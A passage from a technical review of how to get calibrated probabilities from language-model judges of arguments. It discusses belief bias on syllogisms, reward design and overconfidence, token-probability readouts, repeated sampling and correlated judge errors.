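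The name is misleading because Miao and Ungar took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning. The combined prompt also asked for the rating before the solution. The effect is a difference between two requests, and it doesn't show that working through a problem makes a later rating worse. Podolak and Verma found that reasoning first made stated confidence more informative. A negative cosine similarity between average hidden states also doesn't mean that the model stated higher numbers on the problems it got wrong. The result is a poor reason to ask a judge for its number before it has examined the argument.

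Separating the answer from the confidence rating is also not enough to produce a good number. Kumaran's models rated their answers in a separate call, and their stated confidence still had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.68 when they did not reason. A direct test for judges would have a model analyse an argument and then state a probability, either in the same reply or in a new call that includes the analysis. If both set-ups ranked arguments equally well, interference between the two tasks would not explain much of why the stated number is poor.

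*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that a model's hidden states have a weak structure related to confidence that its output doesn't express faithfully. After training that rewarded justified confidence, the model gave lower numbers to its wrong answers, and the hidden states behind the numbers formed a smoother progression from low to high. One would expect this if training taught the model to report more faithfully what its hidden states already contained. But training may also have taught the model to assess its answers better, in which case some of the information was missing before training.

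If this explanation is right, the two signals should be more closely related in models whose stated numbers are informative. If the signals were almost unrelated even in a model with good stated numbers, the angle between their directions could not be what makes other models' numbers poor. Miao and Ungar's layer-by-layer results come from a single model without instruction tuning, so little of this comparison has been done.

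### Confusing validity with plausibility

People often accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion. Many studies of syllogisms, including one by Evans, Barston and Pollard in 1983, have found this tendency, called belief bias. If language models share it, the probability a model states may partly measure how believable the conclusion is.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten open models on 1,280 syllogisms. They combined all 64 possible pairs of premise types with ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and gave each combination one version with a true conclusion and one with a false conclusion. This produced four types of argument:

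| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
| Invalid | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

The prompt told the models to say "valid" if the conclusion followed from the premises and "invalid" otherwise. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the bias with the content effect, where A is the accuracy on one type of argument:

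CE = ½ [A(valid, believable) − A(valid, unbelievable) + A(invalid, unbelievable) − A(invalid, believable)]

The value is 0 if believability makes no difference on average and 1 if it decides every verdict. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 32B was right on the 384 syllogisms held back for testing.

| Type of argument | Immediate verdict | Verdict after chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100% | 98.7% |
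| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100% |

The content effect was 0.348 with an immediate verdict and 0.096 with chain of thought. Across all ten models, it ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 without chain of thought and was at most 0.147 with it. A judge that reasons before giving its verdict should therefore be much less affected by content.

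An implausible conclusion can be evidence that an argument is flawed. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise, so a judge looking for any kind of flaw should reject it. But a bias toward believable conclusions causes errors when the question is whether the steps follow. In a proof by contradiction, valid steps lead from a false assumption to absurd statements, and a biased judge may object to correct steps. It may also be too harsh on a sound proof of a surprising theorem and too lenient on a bad proof of a familiar one.

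To look for a cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues compared directions in the models' hidden states. They calculated a validity direction by subtracting the average hidden state before the verdict "invalid" from the average before "valid". They calculated a plausibility direction in the same way from a separate task, in which the models judged single statements true or false. In the layers where these directions could control the verdicts, their cosine similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64 for Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3 14B. The validity direction's similarity to directions for two unrelated concepts was between −0.17 and 0.13.

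The directions also worked across tasks. Adding the plausibility direction while a model judged validity could change its verdict from "invalid" to "valid", and subtracting it could do the reverse. In nine of the ten models, this flipped more than three quarters of the verdicts at one or more layers. Content effects also tended to be larger for combinations of model and prompt where the directions were more similar.

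This is good evidence that the model's judgments of validity and truth share something internally, but not that the model confuses the two concepts. "Valid" and "true" both express approval, and "invalid" and "false" both express rejection. The directions had their effect in late layers, close to the output, so they might partly represent a general choice between approving and rejecting. The two comparison tasks do not rule this out, because one was about whether a term was broader or narrower than another and the other was about whether a request was harmful. A better test would use another kind of approval, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. If the grammaticality direction were as similar to the validity direction as the truth direction is, the evidence for a specific confusion between validity and truth would be weaker.

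Similar directions also can't be the whole cause of the bias. Chain of thought greatly reduced the content effect, but across the ten models it didn't significantly change how similar the directions were. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain this yet.

Adding a vector that represents the difference between the validity and plausibility tasks reduced the bias. In Qwen2.5 32B, this cut the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 without chain of thought. Accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model made about as many errors as before but spread them more evenly over the four types of argument.

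Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that models confuse the two properties because valid arguments in the training text usually have true premises. The text would then contain few valid arguments with false conclusions, so a model would have little opportunity to learn to distinguish validity from truth.

### How a calibrated judge can still be biased

The same results show how belief bias can go unnoticed in a calibration test. The percentages for Qwen2.5 32B imply that the test contained 75 valid and 120 invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and 87 valid and 102 invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. When the model gave its verdict immediately, it called 169 arguments valid, but 41 of these (24%) were invalid. It called the other 215 invalid, and 181 of those (84%) were invalid.

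Suppose a judge gives the same verdicts and reports a 24% chance of invalidity for every argument it accepts and an 84% chance for every argument it rejects. Apart from rounding, the judge is perfectly calibrated on this set of arguments as a whole, but not within the groups formed by splitting the arguments by conclusion.

| Judge's probability that the argument is invalid | Share invalid, believable conclusions | Share invalid, unbelievable conclusions |
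|---|---|---|
| 24% | 34% (39 of 114) | 4% (2 of 55) |
| 84% | 100% (81 of 81) | 75% (100 of 134) |

For arguments with believable conclusions, both probabilities are too low. On average, the judge gives these arguments a 49% chance of being invalid, when 62% of them are. For arguments with unbelievable conclusions, both are too high, averaging 67% when 54% are invalid. These errors cancel when a test pools the two groups.

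Recalibration based on the score alone can't correct for the effect of a conclusion's believability on that score. It would have to use believability as well, which requires labelled arguments with both believable and surprising conclusions. Otherwise, someone who used the judge only on arguments for surprising claims would get flaw probabilities that were too high on average, even if the judge were perfectly calibrated on the mixed set.

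Bertolazzi and colleagues collected verdicts rather than stated probabilities, so we don't know how much a conclusion's plausibility affects a judge's numbers. This would be easy to measure by having a judge rate the same argument form with a believable conclusion, an unbelievable one, and one made of invented words. If the judge's probabilities of invalidity were equally poor in all three versions, plausibility would not be the cause.

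### Training that rewards only right answers

Developers train many models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and the training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence c, its expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

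A judge trained with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one gets the same reward whether it writes 51% or 99% next to the verdict "flawed", because the reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence. This reward also discourages admitting ignorance, because "I don't know" gets 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also notes that maximising correctness can encourage guessing.

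Public tests of models give developers a similar incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the evaluations on popular leaderboards and found that almost all graded answers as simply right or wrong. Only WildBench gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured how rewarding a model only for right answers affects its stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5 7B this way on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

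| | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Other questions, before | Other questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 53.3% | 53.9% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Brier score | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.46 |

The scores after training match those of a model that writes 100% every time. Its AUROC would be 0.5, and its ECE and Brier score would both equal its error rate, which was 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other questions. The ECE on HotpotQA improved because the model's accuracy rose towards the confidence it was already stating, not because its confidence became more realistic.

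After training without a Brier penalty in the reward, the model still had some information about its errors. On HotpotQA, the average token probability of its answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72. This is consistent with the stated number no longer reflecting information still available elsewhere in the model. The choice of reward matters, because when Damani and colleagues included a Brier penalty, the expected calibration error on HotpotQA was only 0.03.

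But right-answer rewards can't be the original cause of this model's overconfidence. Before the training, it was right only 39.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.53, which is possible only if it was already far too confident. A reward that ignores the stated confidence gives the model no reason to change it in either direction. Damani and colleagues also asked the version trained with these rewards for a confidence only after training, so its constant 100% may be a side effect of training on a different task rather than a response to the incentive.

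Other kinds of training may also raise the stated numbers. In Miao and Ungar's experiments, the average stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B was 45% to 52% on the four question sets without instruction tuning and 88% with it. Instruction tuning changes many things, including accuracy, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding right answers.

A better reward may also fail to teach a model to express doubt if the model almost never did so before training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that, before any calibration training, each of three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses. When the researchers trained one of them, Qwen3 8B, with a reward that included calibration, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise.

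The paper gives a mathematical reason. Let π be the probability that the model writes a particular number, u the expected reward for writing it, and J the model's average expected reward. Then the training changes the score z that the output layer gives to that number in proportion to

∂J/∂z = π (u − J)

If 40 is the number that matches what the model registers, but the model writes it only once in 1,000 responses, π is 0.001 and training barely raises the probability of 40, however high its reward would be. The model mostly learns to choose among the high numbers it already writes. This can improve its average calibration without helping it separate right answers from wrong ones.

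The incentive explanation therefore accounts better for why uninformative numbers persist than for how they arise. A stronger test would start from a model whose stated numbers are informative, train copies that differ only in whether the reward depends on the number, and ask every copy for a number throughout training. If the numbers stayed informative in the copies rewarded only for right answers, that would count against the explanation.

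### Which explanations are compatible?

Most of these explanations can be true together. If training doesn't take the stated number into account, the number can track something other than correctness, such as the model's willingness to commit. Kumaran suggests a version of this, in which training rewards signals of caution and confidence without tying them closely to correctness. Kumaran's probe results also fit Miao and Ungar's account, because in both Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 the direction that predicted the decision to commit was almost perpendicular to the one that predicted correctness.

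Confusing validity with plausibility is a different kind of failure because it can happen before the model produces a number. If the model's internal assessment of an argument already depends on how believable the conclusion is, the number could match that assessment and still be wrong. Making the number follow the assessment more closely would then preserve the bias. The same is true if Kumaran's results come from mistaken estimates of correctness, the one interpretation that conflicts with the claim that the number reflects willingness.

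The evidence about willingness, separate directions and right-answer rewards comes from experiments in which models rated their own answers, or their chances of finding one, on factual questions, exam questions and mathematics problems. Only Bertolazzi and colleagues had models judge arguments, and those models gave yes-or-no verdicts on syllogisms with two premises. No experiment has yet tested any of the four explanations by having a model state the probability that a longer argument, such as a proof, contains a flaw.

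## Can the probability be read from the model's next-word probabilities?

Before a judge model writes "sound" or "flawed", it assigns a probability to every word it could write next. These probabilities give a graded score even if the judge would write "95% sound" for every argument. The score can rank answers better than stated confidence does, but it depends heavily on the prompt, loses most of its information after long reasoning, and usually needs recalibration. OpenAI's and Google's strongest models also tend not to make these probabilities available.

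### From two scores to one probability

The prompt contains the argument and ends so that the next word has to be the verdict, for example with "Answer flawed or sound. The argument is". Among the scores that the output layer then computes are z_f for "flawed" and z_s for "sound". The readout keeps these two and normalises them:

P(flawed) = exp(z_f / T) / [exp(z_f / T) + exp(z_s / T)]

T is the temperature, which the user chooses, and T = 1 leaves the scores as they are. With scores of 2.0 for "flawed" and 1.0 for "sound", the probability of "flawed" is 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.62 at T = 2. Only the difference between the scores matters, so 12.0 and 11.0 would also give 0.73 at T = 1. A higher temperature pulls every probability towards 0.5 but keeps the arguments ranked in the same order, so it can change the calibration but not the AUROC.

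Normalising also hides how much probability went to other words. Suppose the model gives 0.02 to "flawed", 0.01 to "sound" and most of the rest to "The", because it would usually start a full sentence there. The normalised probability of "flawed" is 0.67, even though the two verdicts together received only 0.03. Variants such as "Flawed" and "flawed" are also different tokens, so a careful tester adds up the probabilities of each verdict's variants and checks that the two totals sum to nearly 1.

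*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, called P(True). The prompt shows a question and a proposed answer, lists the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ends with "The proposed answer is:". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option A. The paper's largest model had 52 billion parameters and no chat training. On a mix of correct and randomly chosen wrong answers from multiple-choice tests, its probabilities were well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

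The model did worse at judging its own answers, which included written solutions to school mathematics problems. If the prompt contained no solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually stayed near 50%. Adding examples made it reasonably well calibrated but improved AUROC less. Accuracy and calibration both got worse when Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option in a multiple-choice test with "none of the above", which the model picked too rarely. A judge's prompt is therefore probably safer with two plain verdicts than with a vague third one added.

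Training with human feedback badly damaged the calibration of these models' token probabilities, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely repaired it on three tests. When the readout compares two words, that temperature lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86 and one of 0.95 to 0.76.

### The mean of a rating scale

A judge can also rate the argument, say from 1 for "certainly sound" to 5 for "certainly flawed". Instead of taking the rating that the model writes, the readout weights each rating k by its probability p(k), normalised over the five ratings:

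mean = Σ_k k × p(k)

Two arguments can have the same most likely rating and different means:

| Probability of rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First argument | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.72 |
| Second argument | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.60 |

A model that always writes its most probable token gives both arguments a 2, but the second argument has the higher mean rating, which suggests it is more suspect. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 puts the means on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.18 and 0.40. These are only scores, because nothing guarantees that a quarter of the arguments rated 2 are flawed. Unlike in the two-word readout, the temperature T can change the order of the arguments. As T approaches 0, both means approach the most likely rating, 2, and the arguments tie.

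*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measures how much this helps. Four models judged pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which human annotators had preferred. In the simplest set-up, the judge rated each response separately from 1 to 9. It earned full credit for rating the preferred response higher and half credit for a tie. This measure works like an AUROC restricted to responses to the same prompt, so a judge can't do well just by recognising difficult prompts. The table gives the results on RewardBench, which has 2,985 such pairs, with and without a brief explanation before the rating.

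| Judge | Explanation first | Accuracy, most likely rating | Accuracy, mean rating | Average spread of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 84.0% | 88.0% | 0.103 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 87.4% | 0.039 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 72.2% | 79.3% | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 69.6% | 72.7% | 0.060 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the rating distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean beat the most likely rating in 92 of 120 cases across all models, set-ups and question groups.

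Nearly all of the gain in the table's "No" rows comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied in 17% of the pairs, and the mean picked the preferred response in 72% of those. A tie already counts as half correct, so breaking ties accounts for about 3.7 points of the 4-point gain (0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50)). For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. Using a finer scale instead of the mean did not reduce GPT-4o's ties. When it rated from 1 to 99, its most likely ratings tied in 20% of the pairs, presumably because it used the same few numbers repeatedly.

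Wang and colleagues also tried a cautious score, which lowers the mean when the distribution has a long tail of bad ratings. The gain was tiny (88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o), although the method seems suited to finding flaws, where a small chance of a fatal step matters.

When the models wrote an explanation before judging, their distributions narrowed, so taking the mean instead of the most likely rating improved accuracy less. In the most extreme case, where GPT-4o explained and then chose the better of two responses directly, the spread fell to 0.002 and using the probabilities raised accuracy only from 88.4% to 88.6%. When responses were rated separately, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by 6.5 points for the mean and 1.4 points for the most likely rating, averaged over the four models.

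A judge of proofs may still benefit from reasoning, because these results come from preferences between chat responses, which often need little working out. Even there, the smaller models relied on the explanation when they had to choose directly between two responses. Without the explanation, one of them, Prometheus 2 7B, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on a second test. Reasoning also helped the models that judged syllogisms, especially on valid ones with unbelievable conclusions.

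### Why reasoning pushes the readout towards 0 or 1

When a model reasons for a page before giving its verdict, the reasoning usually comes close to stating the verdict already. Once the model has written that 6 divides 36 but neither 4 nor 9, so step 2 of the divisibility argument is false, the word "flawed" is almost certain to follow. The probability of that word mostly measures how well the verdict fits the reasoning, and gives little information about whether the reasoning is right.

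Write x for the prompt with the argument and r for one piece of reasoning that the model might write. The model's overall probability of answering "flawed" is an average over all of them:

P(flawed | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(flawed | x, r)

A readout after reasoning gives the probability of "flawed" conditional on the particular reasoning the model wrote. Suppose the judge finds a fault in 70% of its attempts and then gives "flawed" a probability of 0.99, while in the other 30% it finds nothing and gives 0.02. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.70, but any single readout is either 0.99 or 0.02.

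A verdict that comes out "flawed" with probability 0.70 has a variance of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The variance within an attempt averages only 0.013, so about 94% of the total comes from differences between attempts, which depend on the reasoning the model happened to sample. Raising the temperature of the readout would lower 0.99 to a more moderate probability, but estimating the variance between attempts requires running the judge several times.

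### The same answers after different prompts

Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang measured this by holding everything else fixed. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered short factual and exam questions from four collections, which gave 20 combinations of model and collection. The prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang kept each guess, its stated confidence and its label, and recomputed only the token probability, as the geometric mean over the n tokens of the guess:

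c = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n)^(1/n)

They computed it once after the original prompt and once after the bare question followed by "Answer:".

| Signal | AUROC | ECE | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 | |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 | 0.149 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 | 0.732 |

The AUROC of the token probability was higher after the original prompt than after the bare question in all 20 settings. In 8 of them, this changed which method ranked the same answers better, from stated confidence with the bare question to token probability with the original prompt. This count includes only settings where the 95% intervals supported a clear winner with both prompts. The better method also changed in 8 settings when the measure was ECE.

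The average ECEs look identical for the two prompts, even though the token probabilities differed greatly. The average token probability was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. The prompt that gave better calibration therefore depended on the model's accuracy. The original prompt did better in 8 of the 10 settings where accuracy was above 50%, and in none where it was below 50%.

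Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction. Stated confidence led by an average of 0.134 AUROC without one, but trailed by 0.019 when the models were told to give only a short guess, with no mention of confidence. Without an instruction, a chat model may be about to write a full sentence, so the probability of a short answer partly reflects the answer's format. That would be the same problem as when "The" was more probable than the verdict, though Kim and Kang don't attribute the shift to any single element of the prompt.

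The other choices mattered less than the prompt. With the bare question, a stricter rule for counting answers as correct changed the ECE gap between the two methods by 0.181 on average, compared with 0.287 for the change of prompt. With the original prompt, the same rule changed the gap by only 0.005. Different ways of estimating the calibration error changed it by at most 0.027.

A judge that picks between "flawed" and "sound" should be less affected by these problems, because both options are short and the prompt names them. When Kim and Kang gave the models lettered options, changing the context moved the AUROC gap by only 0.043 on average, and the method that ranked better stayed the same. The calibration shift was also small for four of the five models but stayed large for Qwen3.5-9B. In the free-text tests, a correction fitted after one prompt did not carry over to the other, so it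 is better to settle the prompt's wording before recalibrating a judge.

Kim and Kang's other experiment is closer to judging someone else's argument. They put an answer they had chosen in place of the model's guess and let the model write only its stated confidence. On average, the model gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer taken from another model. It gave the wrong answer more confidence in 22% of the pairs and both answers the same confidence in 46%. If ties count as half, choosing the answer with the higher stated confidence would be right 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

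The models gave obviously wrong answers low confidence, averaging 0.183 when the supplied answer belonged to a different question. But wording had more effect than correctness. When a trivia question had several correct answers, the models gave the dataset's standard form 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative, and they also tended to use the standard form themselves. On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct one. A model judging proofs this way might well give higher confidence to a proof written the way it would have written it, but nobody has tested that here. The answers were a few words long, and the models wrote no reasoning before the number.

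### Reading earlier layers

The output layer can convert hidden states from any layer into token scores, not just those from the final layer. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief* (Xiao, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a method called EAGLE, which computes a confidence rating from several layers. The model first answers a question. A second prompt then shows it the answer and asks how likely the answer is to be correct, from 0 to 9. Where the model would write the digit, EAGLE converts the hidden states of the last few layers into scores, averages each digit's scores across those layers, and turns the ten averages into probabilities. The confidence is the mean rating under these probabilities, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

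On Llama 3 8B, the combination of several layers and the mean produced most of the improvement in calibration:

| Readout | ECE on trivia | ECE on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, most likely rating | 0.279 | 0.254 |
| Last layer, mean rating | 0.188 | 0.227 |
| Several layers, most likely rating | 0.283 | 0.254 |
| Several layers, mean rating | 0.017 | 0.076 |

An ECE of 0.017 is excellent, but the AUROC on the same trivia questions was only 0.615. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the ECE was 0.004 and the AUROC was 0.551, close to what you would get by giving every answer the base rate. Averaged over three question sets, EAGLE's AUROC for this model was 0.616, compared with 0.605 for P(True). EAGLE's advantage was larger for the bigger models, with 0.641 against 0.572 for Llama 3 70B and 0.648 against 0.550 for Qwen2.5 72B.

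The calibration gain may come simply from flattening the next-token distribution. Earlier layers tend to spread probability more evenly across tokens, so averaging them in has much the same effect as raising the temperature. Xiao and colleagues tuned the method's settings on separate question sets, but they don't report a fair comparison, which would use the last layer alone with a temperature fitted on the same questions. They did compare AUROC for different ranges of layers on school mathematics, where the final few layers gave both the best ranking and the best calibration. If the benefit is mostly flattening, ordinary recalibration would achieve it with less effort.

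Their test of different scales is more useful for someone designing a prompt. On school mathematics with Llama 3 8B, a scale from 0 to 9 had an AUROC of 0.683, a scale from 0 to 4 had 0.647, and a choice between 0 and 1 had 0.610. This suggests that a graded rating works better than a binary one, but the comparison covers only one model and one set of problems. Asking for an explanation before the rating made Llama's calibration worse on trivia, where ECE rose from 0.017 to 0.136, but better on school mathematics, where it fell from 0.076 to 0.058.

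### Probabilities of words and probabilities of flaws

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, object to reading the probability from token probabilities at all. They argue that a token probability describes what a model is likely to write, and that there is no reason to expect it to equal the probability that something is true. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Text about coin tosses may mention heads more or less often than that, depending on what people bother to report. Someone who wants to predict the next toss correctly as often as possible should say "heads" every time. So a model trained to imitate text and a model trained to make correct predictions can each meet their training objective and still give "heads" a probability other than 0.6.

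The same applies to a judge. If an argument has a 70% chance of being flawed, a judge that earns a reward for each correct verdict does best by always answering "flawed", so its ideal probability for that token is 1, not 0.7. Wagner and Abend argue that calling this overconfidence, as researchers usually do, is a category error, because the token probability was never supposed to match the probability that the argument is flawed. They propose that the model state the probability in its answer, since a model that aims for accuracy then has a reason to report 0.7.

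They allow that the two coincide in one case, when the text is written by someone who has seen the outcome and always reports it faithfully. A prompt that lists solved examples, each followed by its correct label, comes close to this, because a model that predicts the next label is also predicting whether the answer is correct. This fits the results of Kadavath and colleagues, whose models had no chat training and became much better calibrated when the prompt contained examples. The objection applies more strongly to chat models and reasoning models, which are the ones people use as judges.

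Even there, a token probability can be useful without being the probability that the argument is flawed. As with Judge B's scores, a correction fitted on labelled arguments can turn token probabilities into calibrated ones, as long as they still rank the arguments by how likely they are to be flawed.

Training could remove that ranking. A judge fully trained to give its best verdict every time would assign probability 1 to "flawed" whether an argument had a 70% or a 99% chance of a flaw, and no correction could then separate the two cases. The repair at temperature 2.5 shows that human-feedback training had not removed the ranking in 2022, but Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might damage calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

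Stated probabilities have a similar problem, because rewarding correct verdicts doesn't train a model to state accurate probabilities either. Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but they answer that training can reward accurate reports directly. This is a good reason to train models to state probabilities. It is a weak reason to trust the numbers that today's models state, or to ignore a token probability that ranks arguments better.

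### Which commercial models expose token probabilities?

Anyone who runs an open model can read its output layer, and methods like EAGLE need this kind of access. Commercial models return token probabilities only if the developer allows it. They usually come as "logprobs", the logarithms of the probabilities.

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, requests can include logprobs only when reasoning is turned off by setting the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so they can't return logprobs.

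Requests for these probabilities can fail even when they are permitted. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested the preceding generation with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 returned the probabilities of up to five alternative tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the written token's probability, but returned a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. A later post reported that these requests had started to work on GPT-5.4. The written token's probability is still enough to bound the normalised probability of the verdict. If the judge writes "flawed" with probability 0.7, "sound" can have at most 0.3, so the normalised probability of "flawed" lies between 0.7 and 1.

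Google introduced logprobs for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but users report that newer models don't return them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer posting as J_Kvt reported getting none from either model in the title, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users reported that requests to the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly begun to fail, and one said that 2.5 had stopped working too.

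The models that still return token probabilities are thus mostly smaller or older, or answer without reasoning. Losing these probabilities matters less for a judge that reasons at length, because they would mostly be close to 0 or 1 anyway. Its uncertainty shows up in how often its verdict changes between attempts, which anyone can count without access to token probabilities.

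## Do repeated or reworded questions give better numbers?

Asking a judge the same question many times gives a graded score without access to token probabilities, and asking about the opposite verdict can show that its probabilities are inconsistent. Both methods can improve on a single stated confidence, but neither reveals a mistake that the judge makes every time. An objection from a second model sometimes reveals such a mistake, provided the judge checks the objection.

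### The share of verdicts that say "flawed"

In the simplest version, the model judges the argument in n separate calls, reasoning afresh before each verdict. If k of the verdicts are "flawed", the score is p = k/n. The model has to pick its tokens at random according to their probabilities, because otherwise its replies would be nearly the same.

Suppose 7 of 10 verdicts are "flawed". The score is 0.7, and its standard error is

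SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/10) = 0.145

The 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.89, and halving the standard error would take 40 samples.

The standard error only measures how precisely the samples estimate the rate at which this judge outputs "flawed". That rate can be far from the probability that the argument is flawed. If the judge misses the false step in the divisibility argument every time, the score and the standard error from the formula are both 0, and taking more samples won't correct the score.

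Suppose 500 of 1,000 arguments are flawed, and the judge accepts 75 of the flawed arguments and 450 of the sound ones in all ten samples. Those 525 arguments get a score of 0 because no sample called them flawed, but 14% of them are. Recalibration can't separate the 75 from the 450 because their scores are tied. GPT-5 seems to have repeated its mistakes across samples in this way on the 48 wrong olympiad proofs, where a majority of five verdicts did no better than a single verdict.

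*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often models give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Students on a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed on 77% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. Across all the questions, average agreement was 89% but the majority answer was right only 48% of the time, which gave an ECE of 0.41. The problem was milder for Claude Opus 4.7, which was tested on 48 of the questions. It reached 80% agreement on 88% of them, and the majority answer was wrong on 36% of those.

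Some of GPT-4.1's agreement came from an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, the majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of questions. A judge's prompt should therefore name "flawed" first in half of the samples and "sound" first in the other half, which requires no extra samples.

### Stable mistakes survive rewording

Other kinds of rewording remove fewer mistakes than one might hope. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from finance exams and financial reports. They reworded each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or adding irrelevant text, and made three versions of each. They then scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1.

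| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistency is a useful warning, since the inconsistent answers were wrong almost six times as often as the consistent ones. But 60% of the errors were in the consistent group, and in 77.7% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors repeated across samples stay as common or become more common as models get larger.

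Highly consistent answers were wrong about 6% of the time in this study, while GPT-4.1's highly consistent answers were wrong 48% of the time in Ding's. High agreement therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed probability that an answer is correct, and users need their own labelled examples to estimate that probability.

Asking different models adds less independent evidence than the number of votes suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses and measured the average correlation ρ between their errors. They convert n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

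n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The main panel consisted of five small open models, each with two prompts. With ρ = 0.21, its ten votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes (n_eff). For a panel that splits 7 to 3, using 3.5 instead of 10 raises the standard error from 0.145 to 0.245. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. The formula for n_eff describes the variance of the votes and doesn't predict how often the majority is right. Adding five weaker models to six strong ones doubled n_eff from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority was right slightly less often (91.5%) than the majority of the three strong models (93.3%).

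### Making the judge consider the other side

A prompt can also change what the judge thinks about before it answers. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, tested this on short informal arguments, such as "Annie must like Starbucks because all girls like Starbucks." (If Annie is a girl, the argument is valid, and the fault is in the premise.) Their method has four steps:

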